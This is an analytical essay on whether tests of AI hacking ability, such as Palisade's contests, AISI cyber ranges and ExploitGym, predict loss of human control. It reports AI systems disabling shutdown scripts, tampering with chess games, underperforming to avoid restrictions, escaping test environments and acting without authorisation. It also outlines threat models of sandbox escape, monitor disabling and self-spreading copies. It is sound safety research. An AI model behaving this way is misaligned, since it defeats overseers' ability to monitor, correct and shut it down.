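# Whether tests of AI systems' offensive capabilities predict loss of human control

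## The claim and the terms it depends on

Palisade Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests how well current AI systems can break into computers. It says it researches the offensive capabilities of today's systems to better understand "the risk of losing control to AI systems forever". Offensive capability means what an AI system can do against other people's systems or interests when it tries, and in this research it mostly means finding and exploiting weaknesses in software and networks. The claim is that measuring these capabilities now can help people anticipate a permanent loss of control to an AI system, which has never happened. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "losing control" and "anticipate" mean.

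Palisade was founded in 2023, according to Impala's *Palisade Research*, a profile in a directory of nonprofits, and had an operating budget of $1.5 million in its 2024 filing. Its executive director, Jeffrey Ladish, previously helped build the information security programme at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The wording of the claim has changed little over the years. In *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, a podcast interview, Filan (2024) used "indefinitely" instead of "forever" when introducing Palisade's work, and Ladish uses the same word in Foresight Institute's *Jeffrey Ladish*, a short first-person profile. Palisade Research states on its website that its mission is to help people and institutions avoid "permanent disempowerment by strategic AI agents".

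Palisade Research studies more than hacking. In an appeal for donations in late 2025, it described experiments in which AI models cheated at chess by tampering with the game, and others in which models disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, sometimes after explicit instructions not to. It enters AI systems in hacking contests, where they have matched top human teams, and runs a honeypot, a decoy target that lets researchers observe AI hacking agents on the open internet. It also briefs members of Congress and officials. For 2026 it planned to study what drives models' behaviour and whether they can copy themselves without human help. The appeal is Palisade's own account of its work, written to raise money, but it shows that Palisade sees hacking tests as a way to track the growth of AI ability in a field where opponents push back and progress is fairly easy to measure.

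### What counts as losing control

Loss of control here means that an AI system operates outside effective human control and that regaining control is very difficult or impossible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, uses a similar definition, in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, bases its scheme on whether control can be regained at all, since responders can still do something about a loss that is very difficult to reverse. The paper adds that an irreversible loss need not end in extinction, since people might survive indefinitely without controlling the world they live in.

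Loss of control can be active or passive. In active loss of control, an AI system acts against oversight, for instance by switching off a monitor or hiding what it has done. In passive loss of control, people gradually hand decisions over to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, counts both as loss of control, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* confines its chapter on the subject to the active kind. Hacking skill is relevant almost entirely to active loss. Even a perfect hacking test would not show that a society had lost control by handing its important decisions to obedient software.

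Severity varies as well. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, read 130 works on the dangers of advanced AI and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. From these they derived three degrees:

- Deviation is harm or inconvenience that people can stop easily and cheaply. A coding system wiped a company's production database after instructions to change nothing; an OpenAI shopping agent bought something when its user had asked only for the cheapest option. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events.
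- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, but people can contain it. In one scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and recovery comes slowly after people pull machines offline. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The remaining four scenarios fall here, and all of them end in human extinction.

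Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control, though they allow that some deviations may be early signs of something worse. Their scale has two axes, severity and persistence, but they used the same damage estimate for both, so the graph cannot separate a brief catastrophe from a lasting one. They also left human disempowerment out of the study because it is so uncertain. This makes Palisade's claim hard to place on the scale, since permanent disempowerment is the outcome Palisade wants to avoid.

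Public usage in 2026 is much looser. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, counts control as lost once people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt an autonomous system, and sets no condition on how hard recovery would be. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called that year's break-ins by AI agents under test "significant loss of control events", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The Loss of Control Observatory, a British-backed project, uses the term more broadly still. It collects users' posts on X and records a case whenever a model shows signs of deliberate deception, manipulation or evasion of safety rules. By August it had recorded more than 1,600 cases for the year, as the Russian outlet Профиль reported in *"Потеря контроля" над ИИ* (2026).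 The same article describes a personal AI agent in Australia that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list to make room for its owner, which is a small deviation on the scale of Stix and colleagues.

The word journalists use most for such cases, "rogue", has the same problem. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) defines it as action beyond the task a system was asked to perform, which covers nearly all of these cases, even minor ones like the gym list. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects that the word anthropomorphises AI systems and obscures the real issues.

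The definition of loss of control determines what evidence is possible. Under the loose definitions, loss of control has occurred many times, so researchers can check whether test scores predict it. Under the demanding ones, it has never occurred, so any prediction has to rest on an argument about how small failures relate to large ones. That argument would still be needed even if a test predicted every gym-list incident.

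### Ability and inclination

An agent is an AI model with tools, such as a command line or a browser, that carries out a task over many steps. A capability evaluation tests what a system can do when testers ask it to do its best and help it do so. This help, called elicitation, consists of prompting, tools, training and a computing budget. Propensity is how often a system does something unasked, or against instructions, in given conditions.

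Suppose a locksmith can open most of the front doors in her street. You can measure her ability by giving her a door, an hour and the right tools, though you will underrate it if you give her the wrong ones. This test doesn't show how often she lets herself into her neighbours' houses. To learn that, you would have to watch her on ordinary evenings, preferably without her knowing.

Stix and colleagues make much the same distinction. They define capability as what a system can do under ideal conditions, and propensity as what it tends to do in real deployment, with ordinary prompts and the usual safety mechanisms in place. Propensity is harder to measure. Palisade concedes that behavioural research so far has mostly produced existence proofs, which show that a model can act in a certain way under certain conditions. It also expects behaviour to become a less reliable sign of motivation as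 models get better at recognising tests.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control would require three factors together: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. The UN panel has nearly the same list but replaces propensity with a misaligned goal, meaning one that conflicts with what the system's developers or users intend. A hacking test measures part of the first factor, but it is unclear how large a part. The *Singapore Consensus* lists cyberattacks among the capabilities that undermine control, along with persuasion, evading oversight, and acquiring money or computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not list hacking separately in its table of relevant capabilities, but includes it under persistence, as a way for a system to stop others from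 regaining control. Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities are necessary, at what level each becomes dangerous, or how several moderate ones might add up.

### Misuse and unauthorised action

Much of the interest in AI hacking concerns misuse rather than systems escaping control. In misuse, the model does what its user wants, such as breaking into a company for a criminal. A break-in that nobody asked for is instead the model's own unauthorised action. The Korea Times describes a case of each. In 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, very likely sponsored by the Chinese state, had used its AI against about 30 companies and government agencies. In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had hacked into outside organisations during testing.

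*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that a model can be dangerous or misaligned without being both. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a common test of hacking skill, the solver breaks into a prepared target to find a hidden string. Because the tester tells the model to attack, the score cannot show whether the danger comes from the model's capabilities alone or also from misalignment. Assessing each danger requires different information beyond the score.

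For misuse, CSIS asks what expertise, money and infrastructure a particular person or group already has, and how much of what they still need to cause a specified harm the model provides. Refusals and customer checks also matter because they limit users' access to the model's skills. For unauthorised action by the system, there may be no human partner to do what it can't. The system needs access, the ability to sustain a long and messy operation, and some tendency to start one. A model could turn a mediocre criminal into a good one while still being far from able to carry out an attack alone.

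Palisade works on both misuse and loss of control. Open Philanthropy's *Palisade Research General Support*, a funder's note on a $1.68 million grant, describes Palisade's subject as the misuse of current systems and the effect of advances in hacking, deception and persuasion on catastrophic risk. The two dangers can overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers people who deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they think AI should be free of it. Palisade worries about hostile groups releasing AI programs that spread by themselves. In such cases, a human gives the system its purpose but may be unable to regain control of it later. Evidence about misuse is therefore relevant to loss of control in these cases, but a successful attack that a criminal directs throughout is not an example of it.

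### Three meanings of "predict"

Someone who says that hacking tests predict loss of control may mean that a low score rules the danger out for now. If a system must hack well to cause loss of control, and this system cannot, then it cannot cause that loss yet. This argument holds only if hacking ability is really necessary and the test comes close to measuring the system's true maximum. A system that already holds an administrator's permissions may not need to break in. The *Singapore Consensus* states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on what the system could do. Testers try to get closer to that maximum by giving models more tools, modifying their internals slightly, or evaluating "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual training to refuse.

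Others use "predict" to mean early warning. Scores rise from one generation of models to the next, so people can see a dangerous level approaching while they still have time to prepare. This works only if the ability appears well before the danger and somebody knows roughly which level is dangerous. The *Singapore Consensus* describes thresholds on such measurements as early warnings or red lines, and calls it promising to track precursors such as self-replication and resistance to shutdown. But it treats the results as evidence about components of loss-of-control risk, and calls the assessment of that risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

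The most ambitious version of the claim is that, of two models, the one with the higher score is more likely to escape control. Differences in propensity can make this ranking wrong. A skilled model that almost never acts without permission could be safer than a clumsy one that tries at every opportunity. Testing the ranking is also the most direct way to measure predictive validity, the degree to which a test score forecasts a separate, later outcome, because researchers can compare many models' scores with what those models went on to do. That comparison requires records of the models' behaviour, which more hacking tests will not supply.

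Evidence for one of these meanings is not evidence for the others. If a model fails a task even with every available tool, it cannot currently do that task. If models succeed at harder tasks over time, the trend gives some idea of when safeguards will need replacing. Finding out whether more capable models escape human control more often requires incident records, and the answer could be no even if both of the other inferences are correct. A test with poor elicitation might underrate every model by about the same amount. It would still rank the models correctly, but it could not rule out any capability.

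Palisade justifies its hacking tests mainly as early warning, a way to track how AI capabilities are developing in a strategically important field. This justification can hold even if better hackers are no more disobedient, but it requires that limited hacking ability be one of the things keeping today's systems from causing a loss of control.

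## Why skill at hacking might matter for losing control

Written out in full, the argument for using hacking tests as an early warning has four steps:

1. An AI system that escapes or resists human control needs means, motive and opportunity.
2. Hacking supplies means at several stages of such an escape.
3. Testers can measure hacking skill in the systems that exist now.
4. By measuring it, people therefore learn something about the risk of losing control.

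Three recent works treat ability as necessary but not sufficient for loss of control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sorts its findings under means, motive and opportunity. These terms come from criminal investigation, where means is the ability to commit the crime, motive is a reason to commit it, and opportunity is a situation in which an attempt could succeed. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar trio, drawn from some theories in psychology and criminology that explain harmful conduct by motivation, capability and weak control occurring together. It multiplies its three factors into a single score. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on power-seeking in AI models, names two requirements, strong capabilities and a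 propensity to use them to take control.

A "motive" here means only a propensity to act against oversight in some circumstances, and it doesn't require malice or feelings. In Cognitive Revolution's *Reward Hacking by Reasoning Models & Loss of Control Scenarios*, a 2025 podcast interview, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade explains how ordinary training might produce this propensity. An agent has to pursue its goals consistently to do long tasks well. If developers train it to solve problems relentlessly, it learns to get around obstacles, which can include security controls and people. Ladish separates why a system would resist control from how it could, and hacking is part of his answer to how.

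### What a system could do with hacking skill

An agent running on its developer's servers may be confined to a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to stop its code from reaching other machines. If the agent can find a flaw in the sandbox, or in a machine connected to it, it may be able to escape. Ladish imagines an agent that hacks its way off OpenAI's servers and spreads to data centres in Russia, China, Saudi Arabia and Mexico.

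Once outside, the agent needs computers to run on. It could try to rent them, but as of early 2026 models could not reliably pass the identity checks for cloud accounts, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Hacking into other people's computers would avoid those checks, but the agent would then have to keep the owners from noticing.

Hacking can also help an AI agent evade monitoring. In his 2024 interview with Filan, Ladish describes malicious software that has gained the highest level of permission on a computer. It can disable security programs and see everything the user does, and it is very hard to detect. An AI agent with the same permission could disable a program that monitors it from the same machine.

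People who want to shut the system down must then find every copy of it. Ladish argues that developers might well stop one misbehaving agent they are already watching, but that hundreds of thousands of copies in foreign data centres are much harder to stop. To show what skilled human hackers can already do, he describes Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. It could take over an iPhone through a message the owner never had to open, then delete the message. By his account, a food company got access to Pegasus through the Mexican government, and health activists who wanted warning labels on unhealthy food had their phones hacked. An AI system with tools like that could read the messages of the people trying to stop it.

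These stages call for very different amounts of skill. A mediocre hacker might get out of a badly configured sandbox. Ladish roughly estimates that a working attack on a Chrome browser flaw unknown to Google might cost a million dollars to develop, and it stops working once Google fixes the flaw. He thinks the best state hackers can break into almost anything if they spend enough, and that most targets are safe mainly because these hackers have limited resources. So there is no single score at which a model becomes able to escape.

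Skill at hacking would not be enough for a system to escape human control. The system would also have to plan, conceal its actions and work for long stretches without help. A model that is excellent at hacking could still lose track of a plan that takes a week. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that systems at the time could not combine all these abilities.

### Why Palisade tests the systems that exist now

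Ladish told Filan that the AI systems of 2024 obviously could not take power. He wanted people to ask what other abilities a system would need to do so, and he thought they would reason better about this after watching what a real system could and couldn't do. Palisade planned to test successive generations of models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at the time, and to use the improvement between them, together with some theory, to estimate how their abilities would develop.

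Part of the plan was to get as much as possible out of current models by using scaffolding, software that gives a model tools and leads it through a task. Ladish thought that a future model might need very little scaffolding to do what a current one can do only with a lot, so a heavily scaffolded model offers an early look at what later models could do. His example was a system that hired people through Taskrabbit, a website for odd jobs. It got one worker to fill balloons and deliver them, and another to buy and deliver greeting cards. The system filled in the website's forms with a general browser tool built on GPT-4, so Palisade did not have to write code for each form. Ladish was fairly sure that GPT-3.5 would have done much worse with the same tool, but he had not tried it. The example makes the idea plausible, but on its own it is weak evidence that a current model's performance with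 scaffolding predicts how future models will perform without it.

Palisade also chooses its experiments to fit its argument. One staff member, giving a personal impression, said Palisade looks for results that current models can produce, that match a step in its own risk models, and that impress people outside the field. Hacking and self-replication qualify because an AI takeover could involve both, while misinformation mostly does not. The same person expects most of this work to leave Palisade's own views unchanged. If models could not copy themselves effectively in 2026, for example, Palisade would still expect them to do so in a later year. A low score would therefore do little to reduce Palisade's concern. Its experiments are better suited to persuading people who doubt that a particular step is possible. Because Palisade looks for striking examples, its successes are not a fair sample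 of how models usually perform.

A test of hacking ability can help predict misuse when the motive is already known. Ladish gives the example of ransomware in his interview with Filan. Many criminals already want to lock people's files and sell them back, so he says one can predict quite confidently that they will use AI once it helps with the work, although not on what scale. With loss of control, the motive is disputed, so a test of ability is not enough to make the prediction. Ladish himself says that questions about future autonomous systems are much less straightforward than questions about misuse.

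### The argument as a product of probabilities

The way the three factors combine can be written as a formula:

P(loss by this route) = P(motive) × P(means given motive) × P(opportunity given both)

"This route" means an active loss of control that depends on the system's hacking. P(motive) is the chance that the system is inclined to resist control. P(means given motive) is the chance that a system with that inclination is skilled enough at hacking. P(opportunity given both) is the chance that such a system gets an opening in which its attempt succeeds. The formula is exact if the route needs all three and nothing else, by the chain rule of probability.

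The numbers in this table are invented, to show how the formula behaves. They are not estimates for any real model.

| Means | Motive | Opportunity | Loss by this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.04% |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.02% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 65% |

A product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor. If the probability that the system has the means is 0.02, the risk by this route is at most 2%, whatever its motives and opportunities. If that probability is 0.9, the cap is 90%, and the risk in the table's examples ranges from about 0.02% to 65%. Someone who knows only that the model is good at hacking therefore knows very little about how large the risk is.

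A low hacking score is therefore evidence that the absolute risk is small, but a high score doesn't show that the risk is large. If motive and opportunity stay the same while means rise from 0.02 to 0.9, the risk becomes 45 times as large. A regulator would want to know about that increase, but the risk may still be tiny, and the hacking score can't show whether it is.

Any of the three factors can cap the risk. *Converging Risks* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists report on AI and global security, uses a related formula in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence, and threat combines intent and capability. It gives the example of polio, where vaccination campaigns greatly reduced the danger without eliminating the virus, mostly by leaving fewer people vulnerable. Similarly, a developer could keep the risk from a skilled model low by confining the model well.

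FAS also warns against reading such formulas as laws of nature, because the factors affect one another. Attackers adapt to defences, for example, and weak points move. The formula for loss of control allows for this, since each probability depends on the ones before it, but the factors are hard to separate when estimating those probabilities. Hacking skill can create opportunity, because a model that can break a sandbox has openings that a weaker model lacks. Suppose the rise in means from 0.02 to 0.9 also raised opportunity from 0.2 to 0.6. With motive at 0.1, the risk would then be 5.4% instead of 1.8%. If Ladish is right that training for relentless problem-solving encourages systems to resist control, motive may also rise with skill.

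### Turning a low score into a safety argument

A developer who wants to rely on a low score has to show why it means the danger is low. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to do this for hacking. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The method is established in nuclear energy, aviation and the railways.

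One can argue in several ways that a model will not cause a given harm. It may be unable to cause the harm even without safeguards, which Goemans and colleagues call inability. It may be unable to cause it with the safeguards in place, which they call control. Or it may be able to cause the harm but behave well consistently, which they call trustworthiness. These correspond to low means, low opportunity and low motive. The template deals with inability, which its authors thought the simplest and best understood argument, and the one developers largely relied on in 2024. It leads from a general claim down to a test result:

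- The objective is to show that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
- Risk models describe how harm could happen. Each has an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. In the main example, someone with technical knowledge but no security expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, and performs as well as an apprentice security specialist. Developers start with the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere.
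- Proxy tasks stand in for the real attack. Here they are capture-the-flag challenges, some for finding flaws and some for exploiting them. To set the pass mark, testers need to know how well people of different skill levels do on the same challenges without the model.
- In the evaluation, testers run the AI model on the challenges and show that they tried hard enough to bring out its best performance.

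Goemans and colleagues list ways each part could fail, which they call defeaters. A company eager to release its model might choose challenges that the model does badly on. A hostile state might have private training data that lets it draw more capability out of the model than the testers did. Nobody can write a test for a kind of attack that doesn't exist yet, so the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline in an emergency. But harm could happen faster than monitoring can catch it, and companies have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. Withdrawing an open source model achieves little, because anyone may have a copy.

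The template is for misuse. It puts loss of control in a separate branch and leaves attacks by autonomous systems to later research. Adapting it would take new challenges and a new pass mark, because an apprentice's score is not a sensible threshold when no human attacker is involved. The new mark would have to depend on the sandbox, monitoring and permissions around the model. Deliberate underperformance would matter more, because a model inclined to resist control might have a reason to hide its skill. The rule about starting with the easiest attack is also a problem, since the easiest route for an agent with an administrator's permissions may involve no hacking at all.

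Once a model's hacking score passes the threshold, its developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause harm. The developer then has to argue that safeguards would prevent harm or that the model can be trusted, which requires evidence about the safeguards or the model's behaviour. The score is still useful because it gives engineers some idea of what the safeguards must withstand.

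### Routes that need no hacking

Ladish himself describes how people could lose control without any hacking, even while they still press the buttons at every stage. In the interview with Cognitive Revolution, he imagines two countries with a billion military drones each. Human staff can't direct that many drones as fast as an opponent that has automated its decisions, so both countries hand the decisions to AI. Businesses face the same pressure when a rival's automated marketing starts to take their customers. Eventually a patient visits a doctor who only taps on a tablet and reads out what the AI recommends.

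Persuasion is another route. A system might talk an employee into giving it access, or hire people to do things for it. Over time, it might steer engineers towards tools and designs that give it more freedom.

Defenders of hacking tests can reply that they never claimed the tests cover every route to losing control, and that the routes often overlap. A phishing message, for example, persuades somebody to give up a password, which the attacker then uses to break in. Palisade was studying phishing and other forms of deception alongside hacking in 2024, partly for this reason. Ladish also thinks that gradual delegation could end in a sudden takeover, once AI systems run the factories and no longer need people.

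These replies are fair and show why hacking remains relevant, but they do not restore the reassurance from a low hacking score. The total risk can't exceed the sum of the risks by each route, so a cap on one route limits only one part of the sum. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the limits are 2% for hacking, 5% for persuasion and 10% for gradual delegation. The combined limit is 17%, and it would fall only to 15% if no model could hack. To draw more reassurance from a low hacking score, someone would have to show that most of the serious routes depend on hacking at some point. That seems plausible for a fast escape from a well-guarded developer but unlikely for gradual delegation.

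### Scores that understate ability

The 2% cap holds only if the value for means really is 0.02. Testers may underestimate that value by missing abilities a model has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in some experiments, models scored lower after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions.

Even a small chance of such an error makes a large difference. Suppose a test puts means at 0.02, but there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 0.9. The formula should then use 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.11. This raises the cap from 2% to 11%, and most of the new cap comes from doubt about the test. The cap could be higher still, because the formula needs the ability of a system that is inclined to resist control, and such a system is the most likely to hide its ability. If half of such systems could fool the test, the figure would be 0.46.

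Goemans and colleagues offer several defences. Developers can set the pass mark well below the level that worries them, so that a moderate underestimate does no harm. They can train the model further on examples of successful hacking, which should bring out skill it was not showing. They can also track how performance changes as models grow and investigate any result that departs from the trend. It also helps to give current models as much scaffolding as possible, as Ladish does.

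These measures should work reasonably well against careless testing, but they are weaker against deliberate concealment. Extra training can fail, as Goemans and colleagues acknowledge, if the examples show a method that doesn't suit the model while the model has a better one of its own. The problem mainly affects low scores, which are the hardest to trust even though they are the ones that could reassure people. A model that breaks into a target has shown that it can do so, unless it simply found a loophole in the test, but a model that fails could have failed for many reasons.

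### Hacking skill or general ability

Models may be getting better at hacking only because they are getting better at all computer tasks. If so, a test of programming or of long office tasks might predict loss of control just as well, and hacking would have no special connection with it. Ladish's Taskrabbit system is some evidence for this, since it relied on GPT-4's general skill with websites.

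The distinction between correlation and causation matters most when someone claims that hacking scores predict incidents. Models with high scores might cause more incidents only because they are more capable in general, or because companies give capable models more freedom. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and have spent longer learning to read.

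Those who find low hacking scores reassuring have a good argument. If a model can't break out of a particular sandbox, it doesn't matter whether it lacks hacking skill or intelligence. A hacking test also measures the ability to break out more directly than a general test does, and it is easy to mark because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. If a developer deliberately limited a model's hacking skill, a general test could overstate the danger.

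Knowing whether hacking skill or general ability is responsible for incidents doesn't help forecast which models will cause trouble. If the two are closely correlated, they will forecast incidents about equally well, and nobody can tell from the scores which is responsible. To separate their effects, researchers would need models with similar general ability but different hacking skill, and a record of which ones got past their safeguards.

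## How offensive cyber ability is measured

Testers mostly measure hacking ability on stand-ins for real targets. The common tests, from least to most realistic, are knowledge questions, capture-the-flag challenges, benchmarks in which a model writes a working attack on a known flaw, and cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. More realistic tests take longer to build. Even the hardest range that testers had reported on by December 2026 had no human defenders.

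### Knowledge questions

In a knowledge test, the model answers a written question instead of attacking a target, and a correct answer counts as success. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, lists such benchmarks among the standard cyber tests. For *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) wrote 100 questions of the kind an attacker might type into a chat assistant. The leading models of the time usually complied, and their answers were moderately accurate. Twenty-three of the questions touched on evading defences, but none covered getting into a network or moving between machines inside it.

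Answers like these matter for misuse because a human attacker can act on them, but they are weak evidence of what an agent can do alone. An agent can test a wrong idea on the machine it is working on and correct it, and a model that answers every question well may still fail partway through a task of two hundred steps.

### Capture-the-flag challenges

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model gets a prepared target, a command line, some tools and a budget of tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. It succeeds if it submits the hidden flag. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They test skills such as cryptography, breaking into websites, and reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code).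 No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

Each challenge tests a few skills in isolation on a deliberately vulnerable target, and clumsy attempts carry no penalty because nobody is watching. A real attack on a company may need dozens of steps across many machines. However, Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, points out that real attacks are much simpler than most of these challenges because criminals want easy money. A model that fails the expert level could still do a lot of damage to a company that hasn't updated its software for years.

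Another weakness of old challenges is that their solutions circulate online, so a model may have seen them in training. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore used 50 unpublished challenges from an outside firm. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them, including one of the 12 hardest.

### Contests and crowdsourced elicitation

Live hacking contests reduce the problem of memorised answers, because the organisers usually write new challenges. They also show how well people do on the same challenges. Palisade ran AI agents in several contests in 2025. In an event with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, AI agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges. Later that year Palisade entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in elite contests. GPT-5 came 25th in one of the hardest of the year, ahead of 93% of the human field and between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world.

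Usually the organisation that tests a model also does the elicitation, the work of getting the model to perform as well as it can, so the score depends on how good a few of its staff are at building agents. In crowdsourced elicitation, the organisers open the test to outside teams, offer prizes, and take the best result as their estimate of the model's ability. If twenty teams try and one finds a good way to set up the agent, that team's result is closer to the model's maximum than the average is. Palisade took the GPT-5 results as evidence that earlier tests had understated what models could do. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-5, so these results are now mostly of historical interest.

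The best result of many attempts is the right measure for ruling out an ability, but it overstates how well a model performs in ordinary use. A contest placing also depends on who enters, and contests reward speed, which favours software. The contests did not isolate the effect of elicitation, because their models and challenges also differed from those in the earlier tests. Crowdsourcing is also a poor fit for the models that testers worry about most, because a developer is unlikely to give strangers an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

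Other tests isolate the effect better because the testers changed only the budget or the time allowed. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens for its cyber ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. A test that stopped at a tenth of that budget would have given a lower estimate of the model's ability.

### Writing working attacks

An exploit is a finished attack that uses a flaw in a program. Often people have only an input that makes the program crash, and turning that crash into control of the machine takes much more work. *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects, tests only whether agents can reproduce a flaw. They get a description of the flaw and the unrepaired code, and must write an input that triggers the flaw.

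*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts where that task ends. The benchmark has 898 instances: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages), and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The agent gets the program's source code, a description of the flaw, an input that triggers it, and a live copy of the target. It then has two hours to retrieve a flag that only code with forbidden privileges can read. OpenAI's agents were attempting this benchmark in July 2026 when they got out of their test environment.

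An agent may capture the flag through an easier flaw than the one it was given, so AI judges read the record of each attempt and decide whether the agent used the given flaw. On 58 attempts that experts had also labelled, one judge agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other agreed on 56.

In the main runs, Wang and colleagues switched off the models' misuse filters and the target's standard protections. They then repeated the successful tasks with the target's protections on.

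| Model | Flags captured | Captured through the given flaw | Still successful with protections on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues use the stricter count, 157 for Mythos Preview, because it allows a controlled comparison between models. For loss of control, the total number of flags captured is arguably more relevant, because a system that breaks out of a sandbox has broken out regardless of which flaw it used. GPT-5.5 captured 90 of its 210 flags through a flaw nobody had pointed out to it, and in a few cases agents decided that the given flaw was useless and looked for new ones. However, a real sandbox would normally have its protections on, and turning them on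 stopped most of the attacks.

The results also show how easily a test can understate ability. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, and the records show that it often judged a flaw unexploitable and gave up early. When given six hours instead of two, Mythos Preview kept finding exploits without levelling off, while Opus 4.6 made nearly all its progress in the first half hour. Each model had one attempt per task and no specialist tools. All the runs together, including the longer ones, solved 239 tasks, compared with 157 for the best single model in two hours. Nobody knows how many of the 898 tasks are solvable, since some of the flaws may not allow an exploit.

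ExploitGym leaves out Windows, phones, human defenders and the work of reaching the target. GPT-5.5's score also greatly overstates what a member of the public could have achieved with the model, because it was measured with OpenAI's normal filters off. When Wang and colleagues turned the filters back on, the model produced no exploits, and in 88.2% of cases the filters blocked it before it had used any tools. This result is reassuring about misuse through the public product, but less so about an agent working inside its developer's own systems, where those filters may be off.

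GPT-6 Astra, a later model, scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze's online commentary *GPT-6 Astra*. Mythos Preview scored about 17% in the original study. If the test conditions differed, some of that gain may not come from the model.

### Cyber ranges

Of these tests, cyber ranges most closely resemble a whole attack. AISI's ranges are small networks of machines with a chain of weaknesses, and the model starts with access to the network. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from reconnaissance to taking over the entire network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Testers count completed steps as well as completed runs, so a model that doesn't finish still gets a meaningful score.

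In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. In May AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a range with industrial control systems that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. With ten attempts each, the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be partly luck, but the success on Cooling Tower suggests a real improvement. A safety argument based on one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next, even if both have the same name.

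These ranges had no active defenders, little defensive software, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted route to the goal. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The network has three separately administered parts and encrypted internal traffic, and its machines run automatic protection software. The model starts on an attacker's computer with no login details and must gain administrative control of the research part. AISI reported in December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that both OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur,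 in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

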